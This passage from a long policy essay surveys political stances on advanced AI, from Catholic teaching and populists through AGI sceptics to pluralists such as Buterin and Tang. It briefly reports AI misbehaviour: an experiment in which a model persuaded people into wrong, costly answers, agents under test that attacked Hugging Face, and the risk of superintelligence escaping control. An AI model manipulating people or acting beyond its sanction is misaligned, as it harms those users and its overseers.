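The Catholic social teaching that grew out of that letter begins with the claim that every person has dignity, whatever they can do or earn, so a machine that outperforms people at every task does not lower their worth. John Paul II argued in 1981 that work exists for the sake of the person who does it, because people develop and contribute to others through it. A cheque that replaced a lost wage would therefore make up for only part of the loss. Andreessen also says that people on a basic income would lose something important,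 but he concludes that markets should be free to create new jobs, whereas the popes thought that employers and governments owed workers protection.

The third idea is subsidiarity. Pius XI wrote in 1931 that a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do for itself. Applied to AI, this would let a town decide whether to host a data centre, and a school or a family decide how children use a chatbot. It counts equally against a distant company and a national ministry that wants to settle everything. Subsidiarity still allows larger bodies to decide some questions. In 1963 John XXIII called for a public authority with worldwide reach, because some problems were too large for any state. The risk that a superintelligence escapes control seems to be one of them.

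Many of the American right's sceptics welcomed *Magnifica humanitas*, according to The American Conservative. But the Catholic tradition differs from secular populism in ways that should make them uncomfortable. Its standard is the dignity of every person, foreigners included, which a majority cannot vote away. Bannon's plan to expel Chinese researchers because of their nationality is hard to reconcile with that. The tradition also cautions against the populist division of society into a people and its enemies. Pope Francis warned in 2020 against leaders who exploit a people's culture to stay in power.

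### More than data centres and jobs?

Until about 2025, the populists could fairly be criticised for having plans for electricity bills and layoffs but none for superintelligence. Since then, Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and Bannon has signed the call for a prohibition, although he told the Washington assembly organised by the Future of Life Institute, "We're not doomers". The populists have largely borrowed this part of their programme from the prohibitionists, as Mudde's description would suggest.

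Sanders's support for a permanent ban on superintelligence fits badly with his earlier argument, in 2025, that the question was who controls AI. A permanent ban implies that no owner could be trusted with superintelligence, not even the public. He can defend both positions if he means that the public should control ordinary AI and that nobody can control superintelligence. But then the populist complaint about rich men doesn't support the ban, because a superintelligence built by a cooperative would be just as dangerous.

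Hawley has made a proposal that is closer to the populist diagnosis. In September 2025 he and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing. The department would also give Congress options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalisation. This would reduce private power by moving control from companies to the state, but it would help with controlling the AI itself only if government engineers could do what Anthropic's engineers cannot.

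A moratorium on data centres could in principle slow the development of superintelligence, but a state moratorium mostly shifts construction to other states. A national one would do more, and the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill would also restrict exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards, to keep companies from building abroad instead. Companies would still train models in existing data centres, however. If methods keep improving at the rate Epoch AI estimated, by the end of a two-year freeze the same chips could do work that would have needed eight times as many at the start.

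Advanced AI would also weaken some of the left's favourite remedies for lost jobs. The screenwriters won because studios needed them. If machines could do nearly all paid work, a strike would cost an employer very little, and employee shares would go only to the few people who still had jobs. Public ownership could still provide income to people without jobs, as it does in Alaska. The state has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s and pays every resident a yearly dividend, usually $1,000 to $2,000 in recent years. Populists who take the prospect of AGI seriously should want such a fund before workers lose their bargaining power, because afterwards workers would have to rely on the owners' goodwill.

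### An easier turn for Democrats

Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs*, written soon after the American AI Action Plan came out in 2025, that Democrats can turn against AI more easily than Republicans. Economic populists among the Democrats already distrusted large companies, so opposing AI fitted their message. Republicans would have to break with the tech right and its donors. They would also be campaigning against a technology that spread while they governed, which voters seldom find credible. Leicht also expected AI to threaten young office workers in cities, who tend to vote Democratic, while building data centres would create manual jobs that Republicans could celebrate.

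In an earlier essay, *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy*, Leicht thought a "Luddite reaction" was the most likely outcome on the right once jobs disappeared. He also wrote that the left had not yet faced a major question about AI that it couldn't answer, though he noted that moderates who want the benefits soon are a complication. Hochul is one such moderate, and she has found the question of data centres difficult.

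The 2026 midterms support part of Leicht's prediction. In a CBS News exit poll, most voters who opposed having a data centre in their community backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one but still voted for Republican candidates. The party as a whole has therefore been slow to turn, as Leicht expected, though perhaps more out of loyalty than satisfaction. His idea that Republicans could win people over with pictures of construction sites has done badly. Data centres became the most hated thing about AI, and if the Cornell researchers are right, much of the cost falls on the rural households that were expected to welcome them.

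### Whom anger might empower

Matthew Botvinick, a researcher at Yale and Anthropic who writes in a personal capacity, fears that this anger will be directed at the wrong things. In *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire* (2026), an essay in the French journal Le Grand Continent, he says that Americans are right to worry about AI and that Congress urgently needs to legislate, but that much of the criticism is aimed at symbols, such as data centres, or at executives' personalities. He thinks the story of corrupt oligarchs imposing their will on "real Americans" could bring to power leaders who would use AI for absolute domination, and that people who focus only on controlling the machines may overlook the need to control those who govern with them.

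The danger is real, because rulers have always needed soldiers, police officers and clerks, who sometimes refuse to obey. AI systems that could do their work would remove that check, and a leader who claims to embody the people's will has a ready excuse for ignoring courts and legislatures. Botvinick works for one of the companies that populists attack, which is a reason to examine his argument carefully but not to dismiss it. His prediction is weaker, because anger at AI has so far produced moratoria and bills to restrict the technology, and it isn't obvious why voters who distrust AI would put up with a government that used it on them.

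Populists can reply that the concentration of power Botvinick fears already exists, in companies that nobody elected. They can also argue that leaving it alone doesn't protect against a tyrant, who could take over a few large companies more easily than many small ones. Populists on the left can add that they also object to the state's use of AI. When Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of the data-centre bill in June, she cited AI companies' work for the federal immigration agency, ICE, "to surveil Americans", according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from her office. Casar, who sponsored the ban on superintelligence with Sanders, is looking for libertarian Republicans to help him close loopholes in surveillance law that let brokers collect Americans' data.

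Bannon is in a worse position to make this reply. In October 2025 he told The Economist that Trump would get a third term, which the Constitution forbids. A president who stayed on unlawfully would need the kind of surveillance that Casar wants to restrict.

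## Critics who reject AGI as the frame

Sanders and Hawley both want Congress to prepare for superintelligence. AGI-sceptics think this is the wrong focus for policy, though they can still consider AI useful. Critical scholars such as Gebru say that talk of AGI draws attention and money away from harms AI already causes, and gives power to those who promote the idea. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead argue that AI is a powerful but "normal" technology that will spread slowly, as electricity did.

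### Present harms and undefined machines

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that because AGI has no particular use, it "cannot be appropriately tested for safety" (abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society). Engineers can test a program that looks for tumours in X-rays because they know what it is for and can count its mistakes. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems with a limited, well-defined purpose instead of AGI.

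This is a good reason to distrust any broad claim that a general model is safe, but a weaker reason to stop discussing AGI. If nobody can show that a general system is safe, governments might reasonably stop companies from building one, as prohibitionists want.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to how longtermists reason about them. Müller and Spielkamp set out its position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They argue that people who call AGI inevitable treat its arrival as a condition every policy must adapt to, when a government could also try to prevent it. They add that estimates of the chance of catastrophe are based on expert opinion, though they look like measurements. Calculations about extinction seem neutral because almost everyone opposes it, but they leave out dignity, justice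 and other things that are hard to put into numbers.

Müller and Spielkamp are right that polling experts on how likely a danger is does not measure its frequency, as tossing a coin many times would. But a government that does nothing about a danger has also implicitly judged how likely it is. They argue more convincingly that such estimates favour dangers with short, simple causes. Human rights abuses, for example, could weaken democracies and leave states unable to cooperate, and therefore unable to deal with a catastrophe. Müller and Spielkamp find this about as plausible as a disaster caused by misaligned AI and say that longtermists neglect it, though they admit that it would take research to show how large this bias is.

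AlgorithmWatch's own work does not require an opinion about superintelligence. The organization develops methods for assessing how AI affects fundamental rights, and it investigates data centres and the conditions of workers who train AI. When it studied chatbots during German and Swiss elections, it found that their safeguards against misinformation did not properly protect regional candidates.

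Talk of extinction apparently does not crowd out public concern about AI's present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in 2025, in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about extinction made readers more worried about extinction but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Funders and ministers may be different, because their budgets are fixed and money spent on testing frontier models is not available for labour inspectors.

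### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres also argue that the ambition to build AGI came from seven ideologies, for which they coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and modern cosmists want intelligence to spread through space. Rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists did much to shape the early debate about AGI.

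They claim that the whole bundle descends from the eugenics of twentieth-century Britain and America, whose supporters tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* adds that the eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. Some of the links are real. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. In the 1990s Bostrom claimed in an email to the Extropian list that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised for the email in 2023.

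Torres argues that accelerationists and the people who fear AI belong to the same political family. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traces both to "common origins". In another article, which DAIR quotes, Torres calls the futures that effective accelerationists and effective altruists want "more or less identical".

Ozy Brennan accepts part of this in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay for a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions most people have never considered, such as that there is nothing unique about human minds and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections.

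The comparison also shows the limits of the thesis, because a senator's belief in elections doesn't predict how she will vote. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists, and Yudkowsky wants a treaty to stop the work that Andreessen wants to speed up. Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research. On that question Torres is much closer to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is, so membership of the "family" is a poor guide to a person's views on policy.

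Torres also accuses longtermists of being ready to sacrifice living people for a vast imagined future. Brennan answers that philosophers usually treat such conclusions as paradoxes to solve, and that the real disagreement is about facts. People who think AI may kill everyone within 30 years worry about AI, while others worry more about climate change.

This holds when the risk is high but not when it is very low. Removing a 10% chance of extinction would save, on average, 800 million people who are alive now, which is reason enough to act without counting anyone unborn. A project that cuts the risk by one in a million would save only 8,000. But Bostrom thinks at least 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future. Counting them raises the project's value to ten billion lives, which outweighs nearly everything else a government could do. Longtermism therefore makes a large difference only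 for people who think extinction is much less likely than Hubinger does.

Brennan doesn't discuss eugenics, which leaves the historical claim unanswered. But an idea's origins prove little by themselves. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression. Ronald Fisher, whose theorem accelerationists cite, was a eugenicist too, and both men's methods still work. History can suggest which inherited assumptions to check, such as the idea that a single scale of intelligence can rank all minds, but establishing what AI researchers believe today would take surveys and evidence of how they behave. The most defensible part of the TESCREAL thesis is that a small circle with unusual premises began the argument over AGI, and that outsiders need not accept those premises to take part.

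### Prophecy as a claim to authority

O'Sullivan focuses more on how people use predictions of superintelligence. In his account, the head of a company warns that superintelligence could destroy humanity, but argues that somebody will build it anyway, so someone responsible had better do it first. The company then needs huge sums of money, and public debate starts to look like a luxury. O'Sullivan says this turns executives into humanity's "reluctant guardians". He describes a "manufacture of inevitability" in which researchers follow the money, other kinds of AI are left short of people and funding, and the prediction looks more accurate because it attracted the resources to make it come true.

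The timing of the forecasts helps too, because they have usually put human-level AI about five to 20 years away. He says this is close enough to justify investing now but too distant for anyone to hold the forecaster to account. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, calls this "deep hype". Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but a promise to transform civilisation at some unspecified date is almost impossible to check.

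In September 2026, Maréchal made a harsher version of the argument in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*. She calls belief in AGI a cult whose members include some of the richest people alive. When Musk's SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, it based much of its pitch on the claim that AGI or superintelligence was close, and the sale briefly made him the world's first trillionaire. Maréchal says she thought these ideas too strange to be worth debating until 2025, when she realised that people who held them were in power. She now thinks they want to make human labour unnecessary and replace democracy with oligarchy.

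She is right that a belief that helps sell shares in a company worth $2 trillion deserves public scrutiny, however strange it sounds. But she describes AGI as sentient, omniscient and omnipotent, and the usual definitions require none of these. Her account of the cult's aims also poorly fits some of its supposed members, such as Andreessen, who wants the world to hold 50 billion people.

The argument from authority explains why an executive might talk about superintelligence even if it were a century away, but it does not show that superintelligence is that far off. It also fits Altman much better than it fits people who ask governments to close the industry down. Yudkowsky has no AI company to enrich. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

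Prospect makes a narrower complaint, about whom journalists treat as experts. When Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", interviewers assumed that people who build AI know best. The linguist Emily Bender objected that they either ignored critics or put them in a "sceptics box". The complaint is fair even if Coxon is right, because knowing how to train a model gives him some insight into how models misbehave but not much into how armies, courts or labour markets would respond.

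### As slow as electricity

The main precedent in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the electrification of factories. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had still done little for productivity. Many factory owners had simply replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. They gained much more when they rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

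"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes the invention of a new AI method from the products that use it, and both from the process by which people and organisations change their habits. Safety concerns slow that process. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because they had to learn on roads with people on them, whereas a program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself.

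Counting users can also mislead. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of their working hours. The same study estimated that it raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%. Both ends of that range imply that AI made the assisted hours 25% more productive. Even doubling that benefit would have raised overall output per hour by less than 2%.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea. They argue that people dominate the planet because of their tools, and that AI is another tool. Narayanan's October 2026 interview on The Ezra Klein Show was titled *Intelligence Isn't Power*. A company can audit an AI system, limit its access and install switches that stop it automatically. It will also want to see the system succeed at small tasks before trusting it with important ones. Their essay leaves out military AI, where secrecy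 and rivalry might weaken these habits.

They favour resilience, which means preparing to absorb shocks instead of depending on powerful AI staying in a few hands. Much of this should be uncontroversial, such as protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report failures and helping defenders find security flaws first. They oppose "nonproliferation", their term for licences, export controls and bans on open models. They think the necessary knowledge has already spread too far, and that if everyone depended on a few models, a single flaw could affect everyone. To guard against biological weapons, they would restrict dangerous materials and equipment, because that works whether a terrorist learns from a chatbot or a textbook.

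Resilience also includes open models and more competition, which Narayanan and Kapoor admit might make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. That is sensible for most policies, but nobody can take back a model's weights once thousands of people have copied them.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power matter more than the risk of losing control of it. Their priorities are close to those of the critical scholars, but the two groups disagree about the word "normal". Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, called her November 2026 talk on the subject *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. Comparing AI to electricity is awkward for anyone who wants schools to be able to turn AI down, because people seldom think of refusing electricity.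 According to the legal review site Jotwell, the case against drastic controls on superintelligence does not apply to laws on deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage.

### The record of 2025 and 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not clearly outdo trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The persuasion prediction soon looked weaker. In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, people earned money for correct quiz answers while a human or an AI model tried to influence them. The model was better than paid human persuaders at talking them into wrong answers, which reduced their earnings. The stakes were low and the human persuaders were not professionals, so the result does not strictly contradict the prediction. In forecasting, the best humans were still ahead in October 2025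 on ForecastBench, which continually compares people and models. Its organisers expected models to match them around late 2026, which would still be consistent with the prediction.

The claim that AI cannot reason has become harder to defend in the two years since critics made it in 2025. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. GPT-6 Astra's 2026 scores on ARC-AGI-3 were even harder to attribute to memory, because the test uses unfamiliar environments. Some AGI forecasts now give dates close enough to check, so the term "deep hype" describes them less well than it did.

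These results still don't measure how useful AI is at work. A mathematician can check a proof, while an employer may not learn for months whether a business plan was any good. Small errors are also more likely to derail long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and cannot correct itself, it finishes a 20-step task 67% of the time but a 100-step task only 13% of the time. Agents can manage longer tasks because they have become better at detecting their mistakes.

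The most relevant evidence concerns AI research itself. "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", an August 2026 essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*, a list of their essays, draws on two case studies in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and Anthropic has since released stronger models, but they suggest that doing the engineering is different from judging what the results are worth.

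Evidence from workplaces mostly supports the view that AI will change work slowly. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard followed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to chatbots and found no measurable effect on their pay or hours by the end of 2024. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology. Yet according to Prospect, it has 55% more radiologists than in 2016, when Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that copywriters and translators have done much worse. Mistakes in advertising copy rarely endanger anyone, so little delays the use of AI to write it.

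Software companies can also adopt AI quickly, especially the companies that make it. This weakens the comparison with electricity, because AI could become much more capable inside a few laboratories while hospitals and factories were still deciding whether to use older models. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that risks arise mainly when organisations put AI to use, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested.

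Some sceptics now accept that AI is highly capable and dispute only the danger. Jerry Kaplan, who lectures at Stanford, thinks something like AGI may already exist. Yet in his interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he put the risk of extinction "right up there with" the possibility of aliens landing tomorrow. Unlike an alien landing, however, advanced AI is something companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to bring about.

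Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis more than their thesis. By September 2025, they were explaining in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" did not mean trivial and that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a deeper objection. It argues that "normal" is the wrong word because Narayanan and Kapoor seem to expect something very like AGI within a few decades.

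In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan founded a research organisation called STABL with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI "transformative" and say that adapting to it will take "dramatic institutional change". They still expect people and organisations to set the pace of change, but they now want evidence on whether AI can keep improving itself, a possibility the 2025 essay had dealt with in a few sentences.

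## Pluralists: spread the power rather than choose who holds it

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose strict controls on AI partly because everyone would then depend on a few models. Pluralists share this fear for a more political reason. Technocrats, believers in national primacy and many populists disagree about who should control advanced AI, while pluralists would rather nobody had that much control. Their plans for spreading power range from discussion software to air filters.

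### Software for people who disagree

Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister from 2022 to 2024, call their version Plurality and set it out in a 2024 book of that name, which they wrote openly online with dozens of volunteers. Weyl had already described the goal as a world of many self-governing communities that cooperate, with Estonia, Taiwan and Wikipedia as models. He is more interested in software that could, for example, summarise a debate among thousands of people than in a machine that surpasses everyone.

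Taiwanese officials used one such program, Polis, in 2015 when they were deciding how to regulate Uber. Users write short statements and vote on other people's, but they can't reply, so there is little to gain from picking a fight. The software sorts users into groups that vote alike and looks for statements with support in every group. In a simple version, it multiplies the share of each group that agrees:

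score = p₁ × p₂

Suppose four-fifths of users belong to one group and a fifth to another. If 90% of the large group and 10% of the small group support a statement, it has a 74% majority but scores only 0.09. A statement with 70% support in each group scores 0.49, although fewer people agree with it overall. This scoring rewards users for writing something their opponents can accept. It also rewards vague statements, and it can't produce a compromise when the two sides want incompatible things.

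### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, starts from Andreessen's manifesto in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agrees that delaying technology does great harm, but argues that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead people to develop the right technologies. His alternative to effective accelerationism is "d/acc", in which the d stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and "differential". He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without relying on a powerful authority. Soares of MIRI and Krishnan, later Trump's AI adviser, both commented on the essay before he published it.

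Buterin thinks free societies do best where attack is difficult. He argues that Switzerland's mountains helped its cantons govern themselves, while the open steppes of Asia made self-government harder. Mountains have also sheltered warlords, so good defences make self-government easier but do not guarantee it. For now, he recommends vaccines that any modern hospital could make from published instructions, better indoor air, secure operating systems and tools such as Community Notes. Community Notes adds corrections to posts on X when people who usually disagree find them helpful.

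In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) addressed the objection that AGI might arrive within three years, long before such defences were ready. One of his two proposals for gaining time was legal liability for people who use AI harmfully, and perhaps also for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over. A hospital with insecure computers would then have a strong reason to fix them, though it seems harsh to hold the victim of an attack liable.

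If liability were not enough, Buterin would have large AI chips stop working unless three international bodies all signed an authorisation every week. The signatures would cover every chip at once, so no government could exempt its own army. Withholding them could cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. The plan is meant to disperse power but gives a great deal of it to three institutions, though they could stop the chips but not use them. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because work that needs a supercomputer now may run on a laptop five years later.

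*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the plan relies on builders continuing to choose defensive technologies and on others admiring them for it, perhaps for centuries. Incentives could weaken that culture over time. Buterin would also fund the work, partly through quadratic funding, which divides a common fund according to how many people support each project. In its pure form, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, so a hundred gifts of $1 bring it $10,000, compared with $100 from a single gift of $100.

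But Buterin admits that a neutral version of this system would fund both sides of a war, because donors can only express support. When he proposed letting donors pay to reduce a project's funding, many users hated the idea. He concluded that groups without a central authority find it much harder to agree on stopping something harmful than on supporting something good, which is a serious weakness in a plan for dealing with dangerous AI.

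### Open models and public laboratories

Advocates of open models want developers to publish AI weights so that anyone can study, adapt and run them. Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that universities produced many of the breakthroughs behind modern AI but can no longer afford to work at its frontier, where training a model costs billions. He accepts that people at the leading companies mean well, but writes that "good intentions are not a governance system". Open weights also protect users from losing a model they depend on, such as the two that Anthropic suspended in summer 2026.

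Supporters of public AI want universities or public bodies to build models as well. They want an alternative to the AI companies, whereas populists who call for public ownership mostly want a share of the companies' profits and power. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, along with its training data and code. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion pieces of text, which implies that training took about 6 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly 1/160th of the computing used to train today's leading models, but MIRI's draft treaty would still forbid it. Researchers and public offices can use Apertus, but it is not a counterweight to OpenAI.

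Open weights spread the use of AI more than control over it. The company that publishes a model can withhold the next one, and running the largest models requires a data centre. Buterin therefore also wants to make it easier to leave a dominant company. One method, described in ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies*, is to build products that work with the company's service without its permission.

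### The trouble with a single good controller

Pluralists argue that AI could reduce the number of people a ruler needs. In 2023 OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees, and Buterin feared that similar tools would let 500 people, or a board of five, control a country. AI could also let rulers watch everyone, which officials in old empires could not do, so opponents would lose the places where they once could regroup. In a later essay, reposted by ChainCatcher, Buterin argues that distance and the difficulty of coordinating large numbers of people used to limit the concentration of power, but no longer do so reliably.

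Solving the alignment problem would not remove this danger, because a perfectly obedient system would also obey a tyrant. *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, an essay by someone who works on alignment, adds that the people who most want power tend to get it, and superintelligence would attract the worst of them. A democracy that controlled superintelligence would only have to "fail once" for a dictator to take over, perhaps permanently.

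The danger therefore grows with time. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the controller becomes a tyrant or loses power to one, and that nobody can undo it. The chance of avoiding this for a century is about 37%, the same as the chance that a hundred competing projects would all turn out safely if each carried a 1% risk of disaster. The 1% figures are invented, but they show why concentrating power for the sake of safety may be a mistake, since it reduces the risk from having many projects but adds a risk that builds up every year.

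This became an active dispute in November 2026, when the blogger Scott Alexander criticised people who urge AI companies to stop on their own and warn the public. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz writes that Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause but doubts it will happen. His fallback, "Plan C", is for the companies most concerned about safety to get ahead and use their lead to make superintelligence safe before less careful rivals catch up.

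In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) objects that Plan C amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist plans to dominate AI, because in both, people who consider themselves the good guys race to build something they believe is dangerous. He has only "medium confidence" in this argument. Alexander has a point that if the careful companies stop, less careful ones will lead, but every company and country can say this about its rivals. *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Buterin's concern that Plan C would make even safety-minded companies distrust one another.

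The argument applies best to plans that give somebody a superintelligence, such as Aschenbrenner's national project or a single international laboratory. It is weaker against a regulator that can only block models, and it hardly applies to a ban, under which nobody has one. Buterin's followers drew this distinction when he polled them in 2023. In nine small online polls, most respondents preferred delaying very advanced AI by ten years to letting a single company, government or international body have it first. In seven of the nine, delay won by at least two to one. These polls do not measure public opinion, but they do show support for delay in a group that presumably included many people wary of regulation.

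### The trouble with many

In the computer game that gave Weyl's camps their names, Digital Democracy is good at culture and diplomacy but bad at war. Critics similarly complain that pluralism has no answer to someone who wants to destroy things.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) asks whether science will discover "recipes for ruin", black balls in Bostrom's sense that are cheap and simple enough for a small group to use. Researchers once accidentally made mousepox far deadlier, and he worries that a similar change might work on smallpox. He expects superintelligence to bring such discoveries closer. Making the system obedient would not help if its user belonged to a doomsday cult, and giving everyone an obedient system would mean giving one to the cult too. Some recipes might have no practical defence, and the only protection against those would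 be to prevent people from discovering them.

Some pluralists hope that many superintelligences would keep one another in check. Buterin doubts it, because power tends to concentrate again unless people work to prevent it. A single program once ran more than 70% of the computers that secure Ethereum, and its share fell below 45% only after a deliberate campaign. An AI that improves itself might pull ahead before anyone could organise a similar campaign.

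A rough comparison shows what pluralists have to achieve. Let N be the number of people who could use a dangerous capability, m the share of them who try to cause a catastrophe in a given year, and d the share of attempts that defenders stop. If c is the yearly chance that a single controller causes a catastrophe, spreading the capability is safer when

N × m × (1 − d) < c

If c is 1%, defenders must stop more than 99% of attempts when somebody makes one a year, but 90% is enough when there is one every ten years. The comparison treats a tyranny and a plague as equally bad, which many people would dispute. But it shows that the answer depends largely on d, which AI can raise or lower.

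### Who finds the flaw first

Software is the easiest place to see how. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw in a program, while its maker has to find all of them. But the maker can search before release. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and the maker and an attacker each have a chance q of finding any one of them, independently of each other. On average, the number that the attacker finds and the maker has missed is

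20 × q × (1 − q)

This comes to 1.8 flaws when q is 10%, rises to 5 when q is 50%, and falls to 0.2 when q is 99%. So if both sides have equally good tools, improving them makes software more dangerous at first and then much safer. But if the attacker's tool finds 99% of the flaws and the maker's finds only half, the attacker can exploit about ten. This is a good reason to give defenders the best tools early.

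Some evidence suggests that AI can help defenders. In 2025 the US military research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. The entries found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Several teams then published their systems for anyone to use, which is the kind of project Buterin wants to fund.

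Security patches only help people who install them. In 2017 the WannaCry attack spread to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals, two months after Microsoft had released a patch. The US National Security Agency had discovered the flaw and kept it secret for its own use, until someone stole and published the tool it had built to exploit the flaw. Pluralists can cite WannaCry as a case in which a central authority created the danger. Their critics can reply that once the tool was public, anyone could use it. AI will probably speed up writing attacks more than replacing hospitals' old computers, so defenders gain most where software updates automatically.

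In early December 2026, US security agencies, joined by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other companies, urged a rapid move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, after advances in cryptography whose details were still unclear. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, warned that future AI discoveries could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. The case supports giving defenders a head start of months or years, but not a permanent monopoly, and the head start is useful only if defenders use it to repair their systems.

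Engineered disease is harder to defend against because nobody can update a human body overnight. If each infected person infects three others, an outbreak shrinks only when precautions cut transmission by more than two-thirds. Air filters that halve transmission, plus masks and isolation that cut the remainder by 40%, would lower the number each infected person infects to 0.9. These measures work whether a virus came from a bat, a laboratory or an AI, but they have to be in place before an attack begins. In a 2002 paper that Nielsen quotes, Bostrom recommended promoting research into vaccines, sensors and protective equipment while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

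So the case for open access is much stronger for AI that repairs software than for AI that designs pathogens. A consistent supporter of d/acc should accept restrictions on the second kind, at least until the filters are in place. Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs* summarises Alex Chalmers's argument that decentralisation works only within a framework that sets boundaries and allows intervention when something goes wrong. EconoTimes reports that Buterin wants wider access to open models but also proposes splitting some models' weights, presumably so that no single holder could run them alone.

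### What citizens' panels have decided

Pluralists also want ordinary people to help write the rules for AI, and several governments and companies have tried this. Taiwan's digital ministry worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, on what they called alignment assemblies. In March 2024 the ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and selected about 450 volunteers who were representative of the population. The volunteers met online in groups of about ten to discuss fraud and false information, including adverts that use AI to imitate celebrities. They supported requiring platforms to verify who pays for adverts and making platforms liable for losses from scams. In July the legislature passed a law with similar rules.

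The Taiwanese assembly probably influenced legislation more than any other experiment of this kind, but its decision was not binding. The ministry chose the subject, and legislators decided what to enact. Nobody asked the participants about the advanced chips that Taiwan makes for foreign AI companies, which are the country's greatest source of power over AI.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", the list of principles Anthropic uses to train its models. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on the online platform Polis. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into principles, trained a model on them and compared it with one trained on its own constitution. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and on making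 AI accessible to people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and users found them equally helpful and harmless, but the public's model showed less bias across nine social categories.

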